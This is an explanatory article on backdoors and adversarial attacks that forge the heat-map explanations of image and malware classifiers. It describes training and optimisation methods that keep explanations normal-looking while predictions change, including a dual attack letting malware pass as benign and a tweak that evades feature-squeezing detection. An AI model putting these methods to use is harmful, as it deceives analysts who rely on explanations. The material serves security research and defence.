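# Backdoors that change a model's explanations when a trigger is present

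## Heat maps, backdoored classifiers and the idea of checking inputs

An explanation backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a machine-learning classifier to control the heat maps people compute from it. A heat map scores each part of an input, such as each pixel of a photograph, by its importance to the classifier's prediction. On ordinary inputs, the backdoored classifier's predictions and heat maps are normal. When the attacker adds a small pattern to an input, the heat map shows whatever the attacker chose during training. The attacker may want only to mislead the person reading the map, or may also use the pattern to force a wrong prediction and rely on the heat map to cover it up.

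Researchers call these attacks explanation-aware backdoors, and they grew out of two findings. By the late 2010s, security researchers had shown that a classifier can carry a hidden rule that ties a small pattern to a class the attacker chooses. Then Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, showed that further training can radically alter a classifier's heat maps while reducing its accuracy by only about two percentage points. Fang and Choromanska (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, were among the first to combine the two, with a backdoor that attacks the explanation instead of the prediction. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, then changed both the explanation and the prediction at once. The fullest account is Noppel's (2026) doctoral dissertation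 at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*.

### How analysts compute a heat map

A classifier has parameters θ, the weights and biases that training adjusts. Given an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ with one entry per feature, it computes a score $f_\theta(x)_c$ for each class $c$ and predicts the class with the highest score. An explanation method is a second function, $h(x;\theta)$, that turns the same input and parameters into a list of importance scores $r = (r_1, \dots, r_d)$. The heat map shows these scores as colours laid over the input. Analysts compute $r$ afterwards, and nothing in the classifier depends on it.

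In *SoK*, their survey of attacks on explanations, Noppel and Wressnegger divide explanation methods by the access they need to the model. White-box methods use the model's parameters θ and all the intermediate computations, while black-box methods use only the classifier's inputs and outputs.

The simplest white-box method, which Noppel calls Simple Gradients, measures how strongly the winning score reacts to a tiny change in each feature:

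$$h(x;\theta) = \left|\frac{\partial \max_c l_\theta(x)_c}{\partial x}\right|$$

Here $l_\theta(x)_c$ is the raw score for class $c$, before conversion into a probability. A colour image has three gradient values per pixel, one for each colour channel, and the method keeps the largest. The maps take little compute to produce, but they are speckled because the gradient in a deep network changes abruptly from one point to the next.

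A gradient also measures sensitivity, which is different from contribution. Take a model with one feature whose output is $\min(x, 1)$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the feature is the only reason the output is 1. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a reference input $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input:

$$h(x;\theta) = (x - x') \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_\theta(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x}\, d\alpha$$

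The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. In the example, with a reference of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full rise in the output.

SmoothGrad averages over a neighbourhood of the input instead of a path. It adds random noise ε to the input many times, computes a heat map for each noisy copy, and takes the mean, $\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}[h(x + \varepsilon;\theta)]$. Around 50 copies is typical, which takes about 50 times as much computing time as a single heat map.

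Grad-CAM works further inside the network. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, turns a picture into a stack of small grids called activation maps, each recording where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the grids $a_k$ from a late layer, weights each by the average gradient of the class score with respect to its cells, adds them up and enlarges the result to the size of the image:

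$$w_{k,c} = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_i \frac{\partial f_\theta(x)_c}{\partial a_{k,i}}, \qquad h(x;\theta) = \text{upscale}\Big(\sum_k w_{k,c}\, a_k\Big)$$

where $|L|$ is the number of cells in a grid. The maps are smooth and coarse. In Noppel's experiments on images of 32 × 32 pixels the grid has 8 × 8 cells, so one cell covers a block of 4 × 4 pixels. The maps also depend on the class: for a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "labrador" highlights the dog and the map for "tabby cat" highlights the cat. The original Grad-CAM paper had over 36,000 citations by February 2026, and this popularity makes the method an obvious target for attack research.

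Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. A neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ passes it to the neurons $j$ that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_j^{(l-1)} = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}}\, R_k^{(l)}$$

with $a_j$ the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_{jk}$ the weight of its connection to $k$. If a neuron holds relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 1 and 2, they receive 2 and 4. The total stays the same in every layer. Relevance-CAM, a hybrid that figures in many of the attacks, builds its map as Grad-CAM does but weights the grids by their average relevance instead of their average gradient.

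Black-box methods don't have access to gradients, so they change the input and observe how the output changes. LIME cuts an image into segments, makes many copies with randomly chosen segments greyed out, and records the probability the model gives each copy for the class it originally predicted. It then fits a simple linear model that predicts this probability from which segments are grey, and uses that model's weights as the heat map. By default, LIME makes about 2,000 queries per explanation. One weakness is that half-grey images resemble nothing in the training data, so the model's responses to them are unreliable. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which assigns each feature its average effect on the output over all the orders in which the features could be added.

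### Ordinary backdoors

An ordinary backdoor changes predictions only. The attacker can plant it through the training data: copy some training images, stamp the same small patch on every copy, and relabel the copies with a target class $t$. The patch is the trigger. An image that carries it is a triggered input, and one without it is a clean input. With a mask $m$ that has ones where the patch goes and zeros elsewhere, and with $p$ for the pixels of the patch, the triggered version of $x$ is

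$$x \oplus T = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot p$$

The patch perfectly predicts the label on the poisoned copies, whatever else is in the picture, so training to reduce error teaches the network to assign class $t$ wherever the patch appears. An attacker who controls the training itself can fine-tune a finished model (train it a little further) on a mixture of clean and triggered images.

An attacker can backdoor a classifier by poisoning very little of its training data. Noppel used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and ResNet20, a small convolutional network. The trigger was a white square with a black border. Adding triggered copies of 1% of the training images produced models that put 99.6% of triggered test images in the target class. In a separate experiment, an ordinary backdoored model had 92.5% accuracy on clean images, slightly above the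 91.9% of the untampered network used as the starting point for the explanation attacks.

A buyer who tests such a model on held-out data will therefore see nothing wrong, since the test images contain no triggers. A backdoor is harder to find in this way than an accidental shortcut, because its trigger appears only when the attacker uses it, which may be once or never, while the feature behind a shortcut appears regularly in the data. Lapuschkin and colleagues, for example, found a classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark, which was on many of the horse pictures in its training set.

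### Why the trigger shows, and what people hoped to do with it

Suppose a backdoored model classifies a picture of a dog as "automobile" because of a trigger patch in one corner. Only the patch supports that class, so a method that traces the automobile score to its source should identify the patch. In Grad-CAM, the activation maps that respond to the patch have large weights for "automobile" and are active in that corner. With LIME, greying out the segment that contains the patch sharply lowers the automobile probability, while greying out the dog changes it little, so the linear model gives the patch's segment the largest weight.

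Noppel measured how far this holds for two methods. The test scales each map from 0 to 1, marks every pixel whose importance exceeds a threshold, and measures how much of the trigger the marked area covers. On models with an ordinary backdoor, Grad-CAM covered the whole trigger at thresholds of 10% and 30%, and 95% of it at 50%, but trigger pixels never made up more than 8% of the marked area. Simple Gradients covered a quarter of the trigger at the 10% threshold and 2% at 30%, and Noppel judges it unsuitable for finding triggers. In an earlier chapter of the dissertation, Noppel writes that Simple Gradients, Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM all clearly pick up the patch, but supports this with example images, which are weaker evidence than the measured overlap. Simple Gradients may cover so little of the trigger because it measures sensitivity rather than contribution. A model that already predicts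 "automobile" with high confidence need not react much to a slight change in one pixel of the patch.

The common claim that heat maps expose triggers is well supported for Grad-CAM but doubtful for plain gradients. Noppel and colleagues observed in 2022 that some researchers expected explanations to help defend against backdoors and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to mislead a model that nobody has tampered with. A defender would compute a heat map for each input as it arrives and check whether the region marked as important is plausible. A human analyst can do this by eye, and two automated defences, SentiNet and Februus, use Grad-CAM maps to locate a suspected trigger.

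Checking inputs with heat maps is attractive because a defender can judge a single input without knowing the trigger or having access to the poisoned training data. But the check assumes that the heat map $h(x;\theta)$ still reflects whatever drives the classifier's output $f_\theta(x)$ when an attacker has chosen $\theta$. Both functions depend on the same parameters, so the attacker can choose them to influence the heat map as well as the output.

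### Measuring an attack

An attacker who wants to defeat such a check has to get both the prediction and the heat map right, and experiments score the two separately. For the prediction the standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|\{(x,y) : y \neq t,\ \arg\max_c f_\theta(x \oplus T)_c = t\}|}{|\{(x,y) : y \neq t\}|}$$

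Leaving out images that already belong to class $t$ matters because classifying them correctly would count as a success. Some of Noppel's later experiments include them, so an untouched ten-class model scores 0.10 instead of nearly zero. The 99.6% above also includes them. A success rate should be reported with the accuracy on clean inputs, since a model that assigned everything to class $t$ would score 100%.

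For heat maps the experiments measure dissimilarity, the distance between the map that the manipulated model yields and the map it is supposed to yield. On triggered inputs the second map is the target explanation, the one the attacker wants to appear. Mean squared error compares two maps of $e$ scores each, point by point:

$$\text{MSE}(r_1, r_2) = \frac{1}{e}\sum_{i=1}^{e}\big(r_1^{(i)} - r_2^{(i)}\big)^2$$

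The alternative builds on the structural similarity index, SSIM, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images in a way meant to match human perception. With means μ, standard deviations σ, covariance $\sigma_{12}$ and small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ that keep the fraction stable, it is

$$\text{SSIM}(r_1, r_2) = \frac{(2\mu_1\mu_2 + C_1)(2\sigma_{12} + C_2)}{(\mu_1^2 + \mu_2^2 + C_1)(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + C_2)}$$

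Identical images have a structural similarity (SSIM) of 1. Structural dissimilarity, $\text{DSSIM} = (1 - \text{SSIM})/2$, reverses the scale, so 0 means identical and 0.5 means no structural similarity.

Some published MSE values exceed 2, though the maximum would be 1 if heat-map scores ran from 0 to 1. They can be this high because, in the backdoor experiments, Noppel subtracts each map's mean and then divides by the map's standard deviation. For two maps rescaled this way, $\text{MSE} = 2(1 - \rho)$, where ρ is the correlation between them. A value of 0 means the maps are identical, 2 means they are uncorrelated, and 4 means one is the exact reverse of the other. The formula is exact for Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM but only approximate for Simple Gradients, which picks the largest of the three colour values after the rescaling.

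Measured values fit this reading. In one experiment, the target explanation was a plain square. The Grad-CAM maps of triggered images lay on average 0.043 from the square when the attacker had trained the backdoor against Grad-CAM, and 1.517 away when the attacker had trained it against Simple Gradients only. The corresponding DSSIM values were 0.055 and 0.529.

These reference values do not apply to every experiment, and an MSE is hard to interpret without knowing what the same comparison gives with no attack. Where Noppel combines a backdoor with a separate manipulation of each input, the map values run from 0 to 1 and all the errors are smaller. In that experiment, an untouched model's maps have an MSE of 0.27 to 0.29 from the target square, and the best forgery reaches 0.047. If the target is instead a small bright patch in one corner, an untouched model's Simple Gradients maps score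 0.037, because they and the target are both dark almost everywhere.

Heo and colleagues classified each input as fooled or not. Their fooling success rate is the share of inputs for which an attack-specific loss falls inside a chosen interval. For an attack that moves all importance to a fixed region such as the image border, they counted an input as fooled if the mean squared error to that region was at most 0.2. For an attack that swaps the explanations of two classes, the rank correlation between one class's new map and the other class's original map had to exceed the correlation between the first class's new and original maps by at least 0.5. They set these limits empirically. On DenseNet121, the swap attack scored close to zero although the pictures showed some fooling, which Heo and colleagues attributed partly to a conservative threshold.

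Noppel considers such cut-offs subjective and doesn't use them in the backdoor experiments, instead showing the map at the 95th percentile of dissimilarity so that readers can judge a nearly worst case by eye. A later study of defences uses a fooling rate, with thresholds based on human judgement. Seven annotators labelled sample maps as close to the target or too far from it, and the threshold was the value that best balanced false positives and false negatives relative to their majority vote. For the square, the threshold was an MSE of 0.084, measured on maps that had not been rescaled to unit variance. The annotators agreed well about the square, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For a target that highlighted the left half of the image, kappa was only 0.45, so the threshold of 0.132 is less reliable.

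## What counts as a backdoor in the explanation

A classifier has an explanation backdoor if it meets three conditions. Let θ be the parameters of an honestly trained reference model, $\tilde\theta$ those of the manipulated model, and $r^*(x)$ the heat map the attacker wants for input $x$. With acc for accuracy on clean test data and ε for a small tolerance, the conditions are

$$\text{acc}(\theta) - \text{acc}(\tilde\theta) \le \epsilon, \qquad h(x;\tilde\theta) \approx h(x;\theta), \qquad h(x \oplus T;\tilde\theta) \approx r^*(x)$$

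On clean inputs, the manipulated model predicts about as well as the reference model and produces nearly the same heat maps, but for any input with the trigger it produces the attacker's map. Noppel and colleagues write this last condition as an exact equality with one fixed map. Trained models only come close to that map, so experiments report how much their maps differ from it.

The first condition can require only equal accuracy or, more strictly, high agreement as well. Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish accuracy from agreement, which is the share of inputs on which two models make the same prediction. Two models that are each right on 92% of test images agree on only 84% if they err on different images. Equal accuracy is enough for an attacker who sells a new model, because the buyer has no earlier decisions to compare. An attacker who secretly replaces a model already in use also needs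 high agreement, since users may notice changed decisions on familiar cases.

Noppel argues that the attacker should imitate the heat maps of an honestly trained model, even where experts have marked the relevant parts of each input. Honestly trained models don't reproduce expert markings exactly, so maps that match them too well could reveal the attack.

The attacker's map $r^*(x)$ may be the same for every input, such as a bright square, or it may depend on the input. The inverted map $1 - h(x;\theta)$ turns the most important regions into the least important ones, and $r^*(x) = h(x;\theta)$ reproduces the reference model's map for the clean input, which hides the trigger. Some attackers only want the map to be wrong. The non-targeted attack in *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* lowers the scores of the pixels that ranked highest in the original map, without specifying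 which pixels should rank highest instead.

### What the attacker alters, preserves or ignores

The three conditions don't specify what happens to the prediction on triggered inputs. Noppel and Wressnegger classify attacks by whether the attacker alters, preserves or ignores each of the two outputs, the prediction and the explanation. Preserving both would not be an attack. *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this classification with five kinds of attack.

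| Attack | Prediction | Heat map | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | alter | ignore | A sticker makes a model misclassify a stop sign |
| Explanation-only | ignore | alter | A trigger misleads software that reads only the heat map (hypothetical) |
| Prediction-preserving | preserve | alter | A chest X-ray keeps its diagnosis, but the map highlights the wrong area |
| Explanation-preserving | alter | preserve | A photograph gets the wrong class and keeps its usual map |
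| Dual | alter | alter | Malware passes as harmless, and the explanation highlights harmless features |

*How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie* (Viering, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes an ordinary backdoor, in which Gu and colleagues manipulated the training data of a traffic-sign classifier so that it misclassified stop signs with a sticker on them. The attackers did not try to control the heat map that explains the classifier's output.

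The X-ray case comes from *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*. Its trigger is a moiré pattern, the stripes that appear when someone photographs a screen. When it is present, the predicted disease stays the same, but the map moves from the abnormality an expert marked to a region the attacker picked. A clinician who trusts the map may examine the wrong part of the chest. Another example in the same paper uses a small network that predicts whether credit-card customers will default. On clean data, the strongest indicators are credit balance and payment history. If education and marital status are both "unknown", which a customer could enter on a form, sex becomes the most important feature and the model looks biased.

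Noppel and colleagues demonstrated the explanation-preserving attack on photographs. They consider it practically useless against malware detection, because an attacker gains nothing if a program is classified as benign but the explanation still highlights its malicious features. They therefore trained a dual attack against an Android malware classifier. The trigger changes the prediction from malicious to benign and makes the explanation highlight benign features, regardless of which malicious features the program contains.

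Noppel's table of published model manipulations lists no explanation-only attack, but one is easy to imagine. Some systems use heat maps to locate objects, and Viering and colleagues mention pedestrian detection for self-driving cars as a possible use. If the software uses only the map's location and ignores the predicted class, the attacker can ignore the class too. Because the categories describe the attacker's goals, a single triggered input may not show which kind of attack was used. The prediction may have stayed the same by design or by chance.

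### Who could mount the attack

The attacker has to get a manipulated model into use and later place the trigger on an input. Noppel sorts attackers by what they can manipulate: the inputs, the training data, the model, or the whole system that produces predictions and explanations.

An attacker with access only to inputs can forge heat maps with adversarial examples, computing a small perturbation for each input separately. Hahnemann and colleagues describe an attack by Dombrowski and colleagues that made the heat map spell out "This explanation is manipulated" while the prediction stayed the same. According to Noppel, computing the perturbations for ten images takes about 90 seconds on an Nvidia RTX 3060 graphics card, even for the fast Grad-CAM method. With a backdoor, the attacker does the slow computation once, during training, and afterwards only has to add the trigger pattern to an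 input.

Poisoning the training data would be particularly worrying because the attacker would never have to tamper with the model itself, but so far it barely works for white-box explanation methods. Noppel describes a master's thesis in which the attacker optimised each training batch for around 100 steps, so that ordinary training on it would move the parameters in the direction the attacker wanted. The attack succeeded in some settings, but it required poisoning all the training data, and a different graphics card or batch order was enough to make it fail. Randomly altering the training images, a routine technique, also weakened the attack considerably.

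Black-box methods look easier to attack through data, and Noppel reports separate work that planted explanation backdoors against LIME and SHAP this way. They are likely easier to attack because they use only the model's predictions, which an attacker can shape through the labels.

Most of the experiments therefore assume an attacker who controls training. This attacker might sell the model or publish it for download, break into a company and replace the model there, or run a service that trains models for clients. Viering and colleagues add employees with access to the servers. Noppel requires the manipulated model to have the architecture the victim expects, so that only the parameter values differ. This limit may not apply when a client uploads a dataset and lets a cloud service choose the architecture, because the client then expects no particular architecture.

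The attacker also needs a way to place the trigger, either as a physical object, such as a sticker on a traffic sign, or by compromising the software or hardware that prepares the inputs. The attacker must also guess which explanation method the victim will use. Hahnemann and colleagues put the number of existing methods at 150 or more, and a backdoor trained against one may fail on another, as the Grad-CAM maps of the model attacked through Simple Gradients showed.

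An attacker who controls the whole system doesn't need a backdoor in the parameters. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that the attacker can keep the original model for predictions, which preserves them perfectly, and take the explanations from another source.

Researchers built all the explanation backdoors described here in experiments. The X-ray and credit examples used research datasets. A lack of reported incidents outside the laboratory would be weak evidence that nobody has tried such an attack, because victims are unlikely to notice a successful one.

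### Borderline cases

Several neighbouring phenomena meet some of the conditions, and loose definitions let them in. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, summarise the known attacks in short formulas. For a red-herring attack, with original model $f$, manipulated model $f'$, clean input $x$, triggered input $x'$ and explanation $g$, they write

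$$g(f,x) \neq g(f',x'), \qquad f'(x) \neq f'(x')$$

An ordinary backdoor also satisfies this formula, since the Grad-CAM map moves to the trigger when the prediction changes. But that map is correct, and the attacker would usually prefer a different one. In an ordinary backdoor, the attacker does not choose $r^*(x)$. To check whether the attacker chose it, one would compare the suspect model with a model that has the same trigger and target class but was trained without regard to heat maps. If both models produce similar maps for triggered inputs, the suspect model has only an ordinary backdoor.

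Models whose heat maps are wrong on every input fail the second condition. In the simplest version by Viering and colleagues, the network gains an extra activation map with a large constant value, and the next layer subtracts that map's contribution. The scores stay the same apart from rounding errors, but Grad-CAM shows the same flat map for every picture, which anyone who looks at a few maps will notice.

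Heo and colleagues motivate their work with an example that is harder to catch. A developer finds that an income-prediction model relies on race and sex, and alters its parameters so that the heat maps no longer show this. A backdoor would be of little use here, because the regulator chooses the inputs and the maps have to mislead on all of them. Heo and colleagues note that the regulator normally has neither the original model nor the training data. The second condition requires comparing the maps with those of a reference model, so it is difficult to verify in practice. A buyer or regulator without a reference model can only judge whether the maps look plausible.

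A single fixed perturbation can sometimes mislead a model that nobody has tampered with on many different inputs, so from the outside it works like a trigger. But the attacker found this weakness rather than planting it, so the definition of a backdoor must also require that the behaviour comes from manipulation of the model. The distinction matters in practice because replacing a suspect model with an honestly trained one removes a backdoor, but the new model may have the same natural weakness.

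A composite attack uses a backdoor to change the prediction and a separate perturbation of each input to change the heat map. It doesn't count because the backdoor doesn't control the map. A model whose maps are right only when a secret key pattern is present doesn't count either, because its maps on clean inputs are wrong.

### In what sense a forged heat map is false

An analyst who computes Simple Gradients on a backdoored model gets that model's real gradient, so it isn't obvious what makes the resulting explanation map false.

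Viering and colleagues built one backdoor by hand, and its workings are simple enough to settle what the map gets wrong. They added a branch to VGG-16, a standard image network. A small detector in the branch looks for a smiley sticker and writes the sticker's position, hugely magnified, into an extra activation map $v$. Grad-CAM will give $v$ a large weight only if the class scores depend steeply on it, so the branch adds the following quantity to the score of every class:

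$$G(v) = \epsilon \cdot \Big(c_G \sum_i v_i \bmod 1\Big)$$

Here mod 1 keeps only the part after the decimal point, so $G$ is a sawtooth that climbs steeply to ε, drops to zero and climbs again. With the values Viering and colleagues chose, ε = 0.01 and $c_G$ = 10,000, the slope is 100 but $G$ never exceeds 0.01. The steep slope makes Grad-CAM highlight the sticker, but the branch doesn't change which class scores highest, because it adds the same amount to every class's score. On the ImageNet validation set, the original and backdoored networks both had an accuracy of 71.6% without stickers and 69.0% with three stickers on each picture.

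Arguably, this map isn't false. Grad-CAM combined activations with gradients correctly, and the error is the reader's inference that the highlighted region is the reason for the prediction. That inference is unsafe even without an attacker, as the earlier example of min(x, 1) showed. Viering and colleagues partly agree, writing that Grad-CAM is not broken, since it is useful for normally trained models and its designers did not intend it for manipulated ones.

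The opposing view is that a heat map should be judged by its purpose, which is to show why a model made a prediction. A map that highlights something irrelevant to the prediction fails at this, even if it was computed correctly. Noppel takes this position and describes forged explanations as detached from the model's true decision-making process. Viering and colleagues also lend it support. They think a valid explanation should exist for their manipulated networks, because these are valid models with almost unchanged performance.

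The two views disagree about what an explanation method is supposed to show, but they can agree on whether the model relied on the highlighted region, which experiments can test. In a dual attack, covering the trigger should restore the original prediction, while covering the highlighted region should change little. Sometimes the model's accuracy alone is informative. One target explanation in *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* is the image border, for a model that distinguishes 200 bird species. If that model still identifies the species correctly in triggered photographs, it is almost certainly not relying on the border alone.

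A map can also be false while looking normal. In a perfect explanation-preserving attack, the backdoored model gives the triggered input the same map that the reference model gives the clean input. That map would fairly explain the original prediction, but the trigger has changed the prediction and the map omits the trigger. A low dissimilarity score therefore can't establish whether the map misrepresents the model, which takes a separate test. Hahnemann and colleagues note an ongoing debate over whether "ground-truth explanations" exist, which is one reason experiments compare maps with those of the original model.

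*When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) uses a different standard, comparing the model's explanation with the one a person would give. By this standard, a forged map that highlights the horse in a horse picture would pass, while a map that highlights the photographer's watermark is wrong, although it correctly shows what the classifier uses.

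Vadillo and colleagues also argue that a wrong prediction is more credible if the explanation fits the wrong class, and that a user without expertise may accept almost anything. An expert will recognise a plain error, so to fool one the attacker needs an ambiguous input, such as a picture with two objects, where highlighting the secondary object makes the wrong class look reasonable. Their analysis is conceptual and includes no experiment on users. A study by Schneider and colleagues, summarised by Baniecki and Biecek, provides some experimental support. In that study, 140 crowd workers gave 3,500 judgements on whether a model had classified film reviews correctly, and manipulated explanations deceived many of them.

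Which checks can help also depends on whether the fault lies in the computation or in the inference. If an attacker has overwritten the heat map in the software, an analyst can expose the forgery by recomputing the map from the model's parameters. Recomputing doesn't expose an explanation backdoor, because it produces the same forged map.

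## Why a prediction and its explanation can be changed separately

A model's prediction depends only on the value of the model's function at the input, while its heat map depends on other properties of the function, such as its slope at the input or its values at altered copies of the input. An attacker can change some of these properties and leave the others almost unchanged, even though the same parameters produce both the prediction and the heat map.

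### A model with three inputs

An invented model, small enough to check by hand, illustrates the point. It has two ordinary features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a trigger bit $t$ that is 0 on clean inputs and 1 on triggered ones:

$$f(x_1, x_2, t) = 2x_1 + t \cdot w(x_2)$$

Here $w$ is a triangle wave that climbs from 0 to 0.01 with slope 10, falls back with slope −10, and repeats every 0.002. At $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.5003$, the score without the trigger is 1.000. Since $x_2$ is 0.0003 past the start of a wave, $w$ is 0.003 and the trigger raises the score to 1.003. Very few decisions would depend on such a small difference, but the trigger also changes the gradient with respect to $(x_1, x_2)$ from (2, 0) to (2, 10). A Simple Gradients map would therefore show $x_2$ as irrelevant without the trigger and as five times as important as $x_1$ with it.

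The height of the wave limits how far the score can move, and its steepness sets the gradient. Whoever builds the model can choose the two independently. Halving the width of the waves without changing their height would double the gradient to 20. Viering and colleagues relied on this independence when they built the sawtooth into their network by hand.

A trigger can also change the prediction without changing the gradient explanation. Suppose we replace the term $t \cdot w(x_2)$ with $5(3t^2 - 2t^3)$, which rises from 0 at $t = 0$ to 5 at $t = 1$ and is flat at both ends. The trigger now raises the score from 1 to 6, but the gradient with respect to all three inputs is (2, 0, 0) with or without it. When the trigger is present, a gradient map would leave out $t$, the input responsible for most of the score.

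Integrated gradients resists both tricks. With zero as the reference, the path to the triggered input crosses about 250 waves, whose upward and downward slopes nearly cancel. The method gives $x_1$ a score of 1.000, $x_2$ about −0.002 and $t$ about 0.005, which add up to 1.003. In the model with the flat-ended curve, it gives $t$ the full 5. A black-box method that sets $x_2$ to zero would also find an effect of only 0.003. SmoothGrad's result depends on whether it averages signed or absolute gradients. If the noise is much wider than a wave, the signed average is close to 0. The absolute average, which SmoothGrad uses when it builds on Simple Gradients, gives $x_2$ a score of 10 because the wave is equally steep everywhere.

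Each explanation method therefore depends on only some of the function's values or slopes. A gradient map depends on the slope at a single point, integrated gradients on the slopes along one line, and LIME on the values at a set of partly greyed-out images. An attacker who knows the method can change the function, or look for an input, to get the explanation they want.

### An attack on four explanation methods

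An attacker can change an ordinary image classifier's prediction and its explanation largely separately, even if nobody has tampered with the model. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018; published at USENIX Security in 2020) demonstrated this with an attack called ADV², which produces adversarial examples, not backdoors. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether such inputs could pass a check of their heat maps.

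For a clean image $x$, a target class $t$ and a target explanation $r^*$, the attacker looks for an altered image $\hat{x}$ that solves

$$\min_{\hat{x}}\; -\log f_\theta(\hat{x})_t + \lambda\, \|h(\hat{x};\theta) - r^*\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\hat{x} - x\|_\infty \le 0.031$$

The first term is small when the classifier is confident in the target class, and the second is small when the heat map is close to the target explanation. λ sets the balance between them. The constraint lets each pixel value change by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of 255 brightness levels. The attacker computes how the combined loss changes with each pixel and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The attacker then cuts back any change that exceeds the limit and repeats the process hundreds of times. Zhang and colleagues found the search more efficient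 when it began with several hundred steps using only the prediction term.

Zhang and colleagues chose four very different explanation methods and had to adjust the attack for most of them. One of these, gradient saliency, is nearly the same as Simple Gradients. To change a gradient map, the attacker needs the gradient of a gradient, which is almost useless in networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged. A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 and is constant everywhere else, so the gradient of that slope doesn't show which way to change the pixels. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the jump with a steep but smooth curve while computing the attack.

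CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, takes its weights for the activation maps from the network's last layer, and the basic attack worked on it without changes. RTS trains a second network to predict the heat map in one pass. To attack it, an extra loss term was needed to pull the representation in the second network's encoder towards that of the target class. For each image, MASK searches for a small region that, when replaced with noise, sharply lowers the probability of the predicted class. Because this map is the result of an optimisation, the attack alternates between updating an estimate of the map and updating the image. Every 50 rounds, it replaces the estimate with a freshly computed map.

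The main experiment tested two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the classifier had got right, each with a randomly chosen target class. The target explanation was the clean image's map, so success meant a wrong class with a normal-looking map. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that uses only the first term of the objective. The distances below are average absolute differences per pixel between the clean and attacked images' maps. Each cell lists ResNet-50 first and DenseNet-169 second.

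| Explanation method | ADV² success rate | Map distance, PGD | Map distance, ADV² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 100% / 100% | 0.10 / 0.11 | 0.04 / 0.05 |
| CAM | 100% / 100% | 0.22 / 0.31 | 0.05 / 0.04 |
| MASK | 98% / 96% | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.09 / 0.09 |
| RTS | 100% / 100% | 0.22 / 0.26 | 0.01 / 0.02 |

The classifiers assigned the wrong class an average probability of at least 0.98, so controlling the heat map barely weakened the attack on the prediction. The maps also stayed much closer to normal than they did after PGD. Zhang and colleagues report that the distance fell by more than 60% for every method, although the rounded figures for gradient saliency on DenseNet-169 give about 55%. Gradient saliency also had the smallest absolute reduction.

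A second measure was intersection over union. A threshold first divides each map into marked and unmarked pixels, and the score is the area marked in both maps divided by the area marked in at least one. ADV² scored above 0.5 for all four methods and above 0.9 for RTS. On a competition-winning classifier for seven kinds of skin lesion, it scored above 0.62 for all four methods. Zhang and colleagues counted a map as plausible above 0.5, a cut-off borrowed from object detection. Nobody tested whether human analysts would accept maps at that level, so the sample images and the distances are better evidence than the cut-off.

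Detectors that don't use heat maps could still catch the attack when its heat maps looked normal. Feature squeezing compares the prediction for an image with the prediction for a simplified copy. Using local smoothing to simplify the images, it caught 97% of the PGD images and about 99% of the ADV² images aimed at MASK and RTS. When Zhang and colleagues added a term to the attack's objective that rewarded equal predictions on the original and smoothed images, detection fell to 16.5% for MASK and 3.4% for RTS, while the maps overlapped with the clean ones about as much as before.

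### The prediction-interpretation gap

A normal-looking map is fairly easy to produce because the attacked image still contains the original object. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried target explanations unrelated to the image, including rectangles and circles with random shape, angle and position. ResNet-50 still assigned 99–100% of the attacked images to their target classes. The images' CAM maps were on average 0.04 from the random patch and 0.50 from the clean image's map. For gradient saliency, these distances were 0.10 and 0.16, so the maps moved towards the patch but matched it less closely.

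In another experiment, the attacker tried to reproduce the heat map of a different photograph, from a class that was neither the original nor the target class. The success rate was 100% for all four methods. The attacker could make a network put a picture in one class while its heat map matched that of an image from another class.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a prediction and its explanation can be changed separately because an explanation method captures only part of what determines the prediction. They call this the prediction-interpretation gap. CAM uses the late activation maps but doesn't examine how the prediction responds to changes in the input. MASK does the opposite. If an explanation map reflects only one aspect of the network's behaviour, an attacker can make the map look normal by keeping that aspect normal.

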